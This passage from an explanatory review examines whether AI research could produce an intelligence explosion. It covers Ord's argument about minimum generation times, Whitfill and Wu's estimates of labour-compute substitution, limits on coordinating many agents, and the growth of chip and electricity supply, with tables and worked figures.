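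However fast the researchers think, a factory still has to make the chips. If this means that no generation can take less than 1.5 months, the generations take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 1.5 months. The table compares this case with no minimum and with a minimum of six months.

| Computing speed (start = 1) | No floor | Floor of 1.5 months | Floor of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
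| 8 | 42 months | 42 months | 42 months |
| 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 54 |
| 64 | 47.25 | 48 | 60 |
| about 1,000 | 47.95 | 54 | 84 |
| about 1 million | just under 48 | 69 | 144 |
| about 1 trillion | just under 48 | 99 | 264 |

With the 1.5-month floor, there is no singularity, but speed still grows 256-fold every year once the floor is reached. Growth is the same with or without this floor for the first 46.5 months, so six weeks before the singularity would occur, nobody could tell from past growth whether it was coming.

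The time a millionfold gain takes depends heavily on how short generations can get. It takes under six years if they can shrink to 1.5 months, twelve years if they can shrink only to six months, and forty years if they never get shorter than two years.

### How short generations can get

Ord's theorem leaves open whether the time per generation has a minimum in reality. Developers could keep shortening generations by using part of each improvement to train faster. Suppose a training run takes three months and each new system doubles software efficiency. Developers could use part of the gain to train a model with 1.4 times as much effective compute, and the rest to finish 1.4 times as fast. The runs would then take 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into a little over ten months.

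In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried a version of their model in which some software progress goes into faster training, and their overall conclusion held. Ord accepts that this could make generations much shorter but expects them to hit a limit. Training is a long sequence of updates, each starting from the result of the one before, so adding chips speeds it up only to a point.

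Extra researchers may not help much either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research also depends on the ability to divide work among many agents, coordinate them and combine their results. That ability has usually kept up with the supply of researchers, but it might not if AI made researchers plentiful almost overnight.

Some feedback loops are already very short. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print the finest chips takes decades, improving a training process takes months, and improving a scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) takes seconds. He doubts that the short loops alone could sustain an explosion. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may improve for a while, but it will probably run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

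The floor on generation time seems to be the weakest point in applying the theorem to real AI. A floor of one second would rule out a singularity just as surely as a floor of one year, but it would hardly slow anything down. A reader replying to Ord on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, suggested the Planck time, the shortest interval that has meaning in current physics, as an absolute floor, but admitted that this leaves room for generations to shrink by about fifty orders of magnitude. The practical question is how much of AI's progress can come from loops that take seconds or days, and Ord's evidence on that is mostly informed judgement.

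### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the standard growth law, any p above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, so people who use it tend to treat faster-than-exponential growth and a singularity as the same thing. Ord shows that they differ even for smooth growth. His example is

dA/dt = A · log A

When A doubles, its speed of growth more than doubles, so A grows faster than any exponential. But the logarithm rises so slowly that A never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same equation, partly because it avoids infinite growth in a finite time.

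Few smooth equations give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, and a slight increase in how fast ideas get harder to find would push growth back below the threshold. When each generation takes a fixed time, such growth is the normal case. It occurs whenever gains rise more than in proportion to capability, as when each generation raises capability from A to A + A². Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero, so he considers this the default form of explosive growth.

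Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result by adding a delay to the kind of equation Eth and Davidson use:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k · A(t − D))^λ

In the model with a delay, the amount of AI labour depends on capability, A, as it was D months earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current capability. Any fixed delay, however short, provably prevents a singularity for every value of r, the returns to research. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows exponentially. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so A takes as long to grow from a thousand to a million as from a million to a trillion. Without the delay, and with the starting growth rate used for illustration, A would reach infinity in under 17 months.

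The delay doesn't change Eth and Davidson's threshold of r = 1. Li and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements feed back instantly, so the shortest loops are again important.

Rising growth rates alone aren't enough to show that a singularity is coming. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year and about 80-millionfold in two, but it would never become infinite. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

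Even telling an explosion from steady exponential growth could take a long time. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer, who sees every improvement and knows the starting rate, could tell the two apart in a model without delays. If progress comes in 1% improvements, the observer needs about seven months and then has ten months of warning. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about 17 months and has less than two months of warning on average. Real observers know much less, and AI progress that arrives in large new models is closer to the second case.

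### Where an explosion levels off

The requirement that gains add up without limit is also hard to meet. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Ord thinks an explosion could stop well before it produced such a reasoner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data may lack information about skills that people rarely write down. A system could also become so complicated that each change causes as many problems as it solves, or the AI that starts the process may have flaws that its successors inherit.

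These ceilings are at very different heights, so two explosions could end at different levels. A company that plateaued at the limits of neural networks might later resume progress by inventing another kind of algorithm.

The importance of any one ceiling is open to dispute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. It considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which might take decades to collect. Ord puts more weight on experience. According to Wiblin's (2026) summary of their interview, Ord thinks even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant new graduate and need between six months and 20 years to do a senior job well, depending on the job. That would delay its effect on the economy, but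 it needn't slow AI research inside a data centre.

A capability measure can also reach infinity without anything strange happening, as in Hutter's chess example. For instance, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kind of tasks METR tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

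The argument about singularities hardly matters if progress has a low ceiling. In the table above, a thousandfold gain takes 48 months with no floor on generation time and 54 months with a floor of 1.5 months, so if progress stopped there, the two forecasts would differ by only six months. They would differ widely only if much larger gains were possible.

Ord's result is therefore a good reason not to forecast a singularity in the strict sense, but it gives little support to the idea of a plateau near today's capability. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* defines an explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. Ord notes that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

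Ord doubts that an explosion will happen, but for other reasons. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he calls an explosion credible but unlikely, mainly because AI research may still need breakthroughs that AI can't supply. If AI could replace human researchers completely, he would find an explosion quite plausible. Li and colleagues recount that in September 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This report makes AI breakthroughs look more likely than they did in July, although proving a known conjecture is different from deciding what AI researchers should try next.

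Ord also cites Davidson's rule of thumb that AI might make about five years of progress in one year and then start to level off. He calls the five years guesswork. Depending on where AI started, such a burst could end while people can still control the systems, or it could continue past that point.

Another reader on Forethought's newsletter objected that Ord describes a single line of models, each training the next. The reader imagines many lines competing for compute, where models that find better improvements get to run more experiments and the others die out. Such a population might keep improving after any single line had got stuck. But each generation would still take time. If ten companies each need ten months to train a model and start one month apart, a new model appears every month, but if it builds only on models finished before its training began, it still comes out at least ten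 months after them. Such competition could raise the level at which growth stops, but it wouldn't bring back the singularity.

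## Whitfill and Wu's test of whether computing power limits AI research

Training time limits how soon AI researchers get their results, and the supply of chips limits how many ideas they can test at once. A company that used AI for all its research could have millions of artificial researchers, but it would still test their ideas mainly by training models. On fixed hardware, having more ideas wouldn't let it run more of these experiments. Better planning would get more out of each experiment, up to a point. Beyond that, sceptics of a software-only explosion expect progress to slow, because later discoveries take more experiments than earlier ones.

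Whether they are right depends on how easily research labour can replace compute. Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the spending of four AI companies.

### How high the ceiling is

Economists often describe production from two inputs with this formula:

F = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour, and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). In Tadepalli's model σ measured how easily one research task could replace another, but here it measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and a shortage of either input eventually limits research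 effort, however much there is of the other.

The reason is that when ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With endless labour, only the compute term is left:

F = [aK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = a^(1/ρ) · K

With a = 0.5 and K = 1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4, when ρ = −0.5, and 0.5^(−5), or 32, when ρ = −0.2. The table shows how many times faster research goes as labour increases, ignoring any duplicated work.

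| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Endless labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI note that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American factories. Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if σ were similar for AI research, unlimited labour would make the research only about six times faster.

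Acceleration ends well before research reaches the ceiling. In Eth and Davidson's model, each 1% gain in software supplies 1% more labour, and growth speeds up only if this raises research effort by more than 1/r per cent, where r is the returns to research. With a = 0.5, 1% more labour at first adds 0.5% to effort, and adds less as labour grows if ρ is negative. If ρ is −0.2 and r is 4, the top of Eth and Davidson's range before they cut it to allow for compute, growth accelerates until labour reaches 243 times its starting level and research is 7.6 times as fast. With r = 3, it accelerates only until labour has grown 32-fold, and with r = 2 it never accelerates.

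The starting level here is the labour of today's human staff. If the first automated researchers supplied 36 times as much, software could improve only about another sevenfold before acceleration ended, even with r = 4. It would keep improving after that, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

### What the companies bought

Whitfill and Wu put the formula into the same equation for software progress that Eth and Davidson use. They derive three conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware, which in Eth and Davidson's terms are:

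| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 | (1−a) · r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because it would let even a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion. The forecast therefore depends on whether σ is below 1.

To estimate σ, they assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. That gives

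ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/c) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and c is the price of compute. Suppose compute halves in price relative to wages. A company with σ = 1 would then use twice as much compute per person and split its budget as before. If it used more than twice as much, σ would be above 1.

Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that when compute's relative price halves, companies use about six times as much of it per person. On this estimate, labour replaces compute easily, so compute puts no ceiling on AI research.

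But the compute that a useful experiment needs may grow with the models. A technique that improves a small model can fail in a large one, so a company may have to test it at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for researchers' ability to learn from smaller runs. If they can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

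The two estimates support opposite conclusions because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, so a frontier-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. If the company now spends a larger share of its budget on compute, it appears to be switching to an input that has become cheaper, as buyers do if one input can replace another. But if we measure the input in experiments instead, the company is spending a larger share on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that it can't manage without it.

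### Problems with the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation with different data and assumptions.

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 falls on the other side of 1. With a = 0.5, it implies a ceiling of about 325 times the present speed, which is high enough to allow a very large burst of progress.

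The frontier-experiments estimate has a deeper problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed, and that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Using the ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. This leaves the regression to explain only how staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices, so its very close fit is no reason to trust it.

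The ratio is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Most of the rest went on scaling experiments, synthetic data and other research. Part of the gap may come from differences in what each source counts as training. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, but a ratio that drifted as chips got cheaper would.

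A reader of an early draft noticed that Whitfill and Wu's method implies OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, though the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. The wage figures for several companies come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The model also treats all researchers as equally skilled and fast, so it can't show what happens when they become cleverer.

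Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the estimates. The data for raw compute are better, but if raw compute were the right input, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate. Neither estimate is strong enough to show whether σ is above 1.

Even a middle assumption, σ = 1, makes an explosion much harder. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of spending on AI research, which suggests a = 2/3. An explosion then requires returns to research above 3, and all their central estimates are lower. Eth and Davidson halved their range to between 0.5 and 2, which corresponds to σ = 1 and a = 0.5. With a = 2/3, the range would be 0.33 to 1.33, mostly below the threshold of 1.

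### Davidson's reply

Davidson answered the sceptics a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper came out. He doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI. Those estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AIs doing research might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

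Davidson also finds a low ceiling implausible in itself, because an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. He thinks this would make research more than ten times faster, and probably more than thirty times, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Since he based this range on his judgement about the ceiling, it isn't independent evidence that the ceiling is high. He accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower one.

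A thought experiment from one of his readers gives some reason to doubt that sceptic's view. Imagine a company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If that company would progress ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better staff to run out at exactly today's human level. The sceptic can reply that the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas real AI researchers keep asking for more. That reply is consistent, but it implies that extra compute would be almost useless to the slow company. This is hard to believe, because the company could at least use it to run automated searches.

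Davidson's most important argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm trains a model of a given ability with half the compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Effective compute for experiments then grows along with labour, and doubling both inputs doubles F whatever σ is. The condition for an explosion is again r > 1, and the ceiling rises as software improves.

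This doesn't work if useful experiments have to keep pace with the frontier. Better algorithms make experiments and the frontier model more powerful in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. A company could avoid this limit by holding its best model at a fixed ability and using the computing power it saves to run more experiments. It would give up larger models for a while in exchange for faster research.

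Davidson objects that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run. That is evidence against a strict bottleneck for the world as a whole. But the leading companies may have kept up their own experiments by spending more. A company that raises its budget for a model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half its training compute for 500 runs at a thousandth of full size. There is also reason to doubt that small experiments are enough, because Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains came from innovations that help more at larger scale.

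Newer evidence suggests that good judgement can replace some compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and 24 human experts direct experiments on eight AI research problems, with the same coding agent running them all. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less computing time (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4). Among leading models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Getting twice as much from each hour of compute in effect doubles K, which also doubles the ceiling.

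However, each run had a single graphics chip for at most 40 hours, and the problems were chosen to give quick, easily checked results. The models saved time on that chip, which can't be freely exchanged for using fewer chips. Their final scores, ignoring how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. So the models became much quicker at reaching results that experts can reach, but their progress beyond those results did not accelerate to match.

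Davidson concludes that compute probably won't hold back the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Compute may become a limit sooner than he suggests. With a thousandfold increase in labour, the formula already gives a tenfold speed-up at ρ = −0.2 and a 32-fold speed-up at ρ = 0, though he sees little difference between the two values until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

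A fixed supply of chips also creates a more immediate shortage, because AI researchers themselves run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running AI and the compute for experiments as separate inputs, either of which could become the bottleneck. A company that gives half its experimental chips to new agents has more researchers but can run only half as many experiments. If agents had to bid for chips, they would compete both with each other and with the experiments they wanted to run.

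### Dividing the work among agents

Even with ample compute, a million researchers help only if they can do different things, because repeating a discovery adds almost nothing. Eth and Davidson's exponent λ allows for some duplication but sets no maximum speed, so enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in an afternoon.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds a limit on how much research effort people or agents can use at one time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the limit, and inventing those tools is itself research.

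The result depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, Eth and Davidson's conclusion stands. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without continuing to raise it.

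The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the losses to be severe. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that adding agents brings more and more repetition, because similar models produce similar solutions. He writes that a researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He also thinks agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential.

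Lambert's example mostly shows the limits of a human supervisor. He says AI will soon run into the same problem, but he doesn't explain why a system that can do a researcher's whole job couldn't also plan hundreds of tasks. Trammell thinks artificial researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the old ones knew. He agrees that copies share biases, and says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train agents to differ more than people do.

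Duplicated work is already a problem in small teams. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while working on a piece of software. Two of them independently chose the same next step. One then posted a note claiming the work so that the others would avoid it. Within 13 minutes, the two agents had each built the same two features, and the duplicates added nothing to the best score. The other agent could learn of the claim only by rereading the right note.

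Larger teams can still save time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reports Ord's analysis of results that OpenAI published for SEC-Bench Pro, a set of software-security tasks. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents used about twice as many tokens in total, and sixteen used about four times as many. If all agents work at the same pace, four finish in half the time one agent needs and sixteen in a quarter, which matches λ = 0.5. Because larger teams use more compute for the same result, a company that relied on them would get each answer sooner but fewer answers overall if its chips were already fully busy.

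Better organisation reduces the waste. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that had specialised roles and shared what they learned wrote programs for graphics chips that ran in 1.9 to 27.5% less time than those of agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared without roles. Because the second range has a higher maximum, sharing without roles must have done worse than not sharing in at least one comparison.

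Agents can improve their own organisation by writing software, so poor coordination seems more likely to slow an explosion than to end it. A shortage of experiments is harder to overcome on fixed hardware. If experiments must stay close to the size of the frontier model, research speed has a ceiling that better-organised agents can't raise, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. If small experiments are enough, software can keep reducing the computing power they need, and the explosion could continue until it reached the limits of the chips.

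Both limits could be measured more directly. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how far they get in a fixed time. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Testing this at the frontier would require a training run that very few organisations can afford.

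## The build-out of chips and electricity

Models of a software-only explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, but the real stock is growing fast. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (introduced in 2022) that would supply the same computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled during that year.

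OpenAI's capacity grew faster than the total. The data centres it rents could draw 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity capacity, at about fourfold a year.

Worldwide growth in AI chip sales has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too, because older chips will make up a shrinking share of it.

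A leading company's compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if the company takes a larger share. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so taking over every other AI chip in the world would have given it only seven to ten times as much compute as it had. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip factories allowed.

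Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer gain share, quadrupling their compute each year would require this spending to more than double annually. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $16 trillion in 2031, about a seventh of the world's present output. Nobody could afford that unless AI had already made the whole economy grow much faster. Otherwise, compute growth has to slow within a few years, though Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop. Even flat spending would keep adding chips, and each year's chips would be better.

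### What limits construction now

The shortages vary by place and year. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have to store chips because it had no finished buildings to plug them into. By May 2026 the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which suggests that working chips were scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on new capacity, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Memory is also short, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that he saw no relief until 2028.

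Electricity looks like a bigger problem for the end of the decade. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that all data centres together used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average draw of 108 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted just over 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw more than 10 GW before any cooling. If that draw doubled every year, which is slower than OpenAI's has grown, it would reach 320 GW by the end of 2030. Either growth will slow well before then or the agency's projection is far too low.

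Grids can't expand nearly that fast. The agency estimated that building a transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years, and that delays threatened about a fifth of planned data centres. Companies can avoid the wait by generating their own power, usually from gas, but by late 2025 GE Vernova had sold nearly all the gas turbines it could deliver before 2029. Opponents also blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition.

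Data-centre buildings go up quickly. Elon Musk's xAI got its first Colossus data centre running in 122 days in 2024, and Chinese builders can complete 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity in about a year.

A lack of money could stop the build-out faster than any of these shortages. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's share-offering documents describe plans to spend as much as $567 billion over the coming years (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Anthropic has to pay for the compute, but its customers can leave whenever they like, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions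 in compute*. If they left, the company would have plenty of chips but little money to buy the next generation.

### Plenty of electricity and too few chips

Chips limit China's AI build-out more than electricity does. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power supply that could help narrow the gap with the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 GW by the end of 2026, over 40% of the US figure of 56 GW. But only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, about a seventh of the US share of 72%, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

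Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its power capacity from satellite photographs. The number and type of cooling units on a roof indicate how much heat the servers below give off, and so how much power they can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. Vapour above a cooling tower and moving fans showed that three of them were running.

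Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, which brings the total to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, puts that site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to 5.5%.

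Inefficient chips explain only part of this gap. Horinger's working buildings have 170 megawatts of power for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. If Horinger's chips were as efficient as OpenAI's, the same electricity would support nearly twice as much compute, still only about a tenth of Colossus 2's. The rest of the gap comes from the sites' different sizes, and Huawei has few chips to fill a larger one.

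American export controls limit the chips and chip-making technology that China can buy. Huawei's tightest constraint is now high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold, which offsets much of Huawei's gain in memory. Together, these ratios imply that Huawei's total output of computing power rises from about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's to about a hundredth.

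A possible counterexample is a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips, which the AI company Z.ai has reportedly finished and partly switched on (James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would take over 600,000 Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only about 907,000 in total by March 2026. Most of the site is probably still empty, unless other Chinese manufacturers are supplying it on a large scale.

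### Customers and research on the same chips

A company has to divide its chips among serving customers, running experiments and training its next model. The published figures are rough, and most come from the press.

Epoch AI cites reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on serving users and $1 billion on research compute, the last being one year's share of a larger purchase spread over several years. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI takes a figure of $4.1 billion for research and training from press reports and calculates $2.7 billion for serving customers from the company's profit margin. According to Anthropic's IPO filing, its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

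| Company and period | Compute spending | Share serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.8 billion | 31% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | under 33% |

These shares come from different methods, so the dip in Anthropic's may not be real. Research kept most of the compute even though the company's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

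Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training run is a small part of research spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, as it is at OpenAI. They think a leading company has particular reason to spend heavily on experiments, because it has to find out which of many plausible directions work at scale.

Demand from customers is growing faster than the capacity to serve them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number people use grows about tenfold. Newer measurements show a somewhat smaller gap. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, because memory and the links between chips had improved along with computing power.

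Rising demand from customers can slow the growth of compute for research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 30 to serve customers and 70 for research. A year later it has 400 units, but its customers want ten times as many tokens. If each token takes as much compute as before, serving them takes 300 units and leaves 100 for research, an increase of 43% instead of fourfold. After another year at the same rates, customers would need 3,000 units and the company would have only 1,600. It would have to raise prices, ration use or switch customers to smaller models. If better software cut the compute per token to a third every year, customers' needs would grow only 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the company's compute, and research would not be squeezed.

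AIs that do research add to the demand for chips, so copies of the same model working as customer-service agents, programmers and researchers can compete for them even while the total stock triples every year. This scarcity depends on how fast the uses for compute multiply, so it's poor evidence that AI progress is about to stall.

### What slower growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon at 50% reliability. They assume that training compute and algorithms together determine the horizon and that better algorithms come only from experiments, which also take compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then in the long run

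growth of horizon = ε · (1 + r) · growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. The returns to research, λ/β, are written as r. Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. With r at 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that they borrowed, horizons grow about nine-tenths as fast as compute, and halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

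One projection bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month task horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI must complete the tasks 80% of the time, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the trend suggests.

A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen at the slower pace. If horizons double every 7 months for three years and every 14 months after that, a goal eight doublings away arrives 20 months late, and one twelve doublings away arrives 48 months late.

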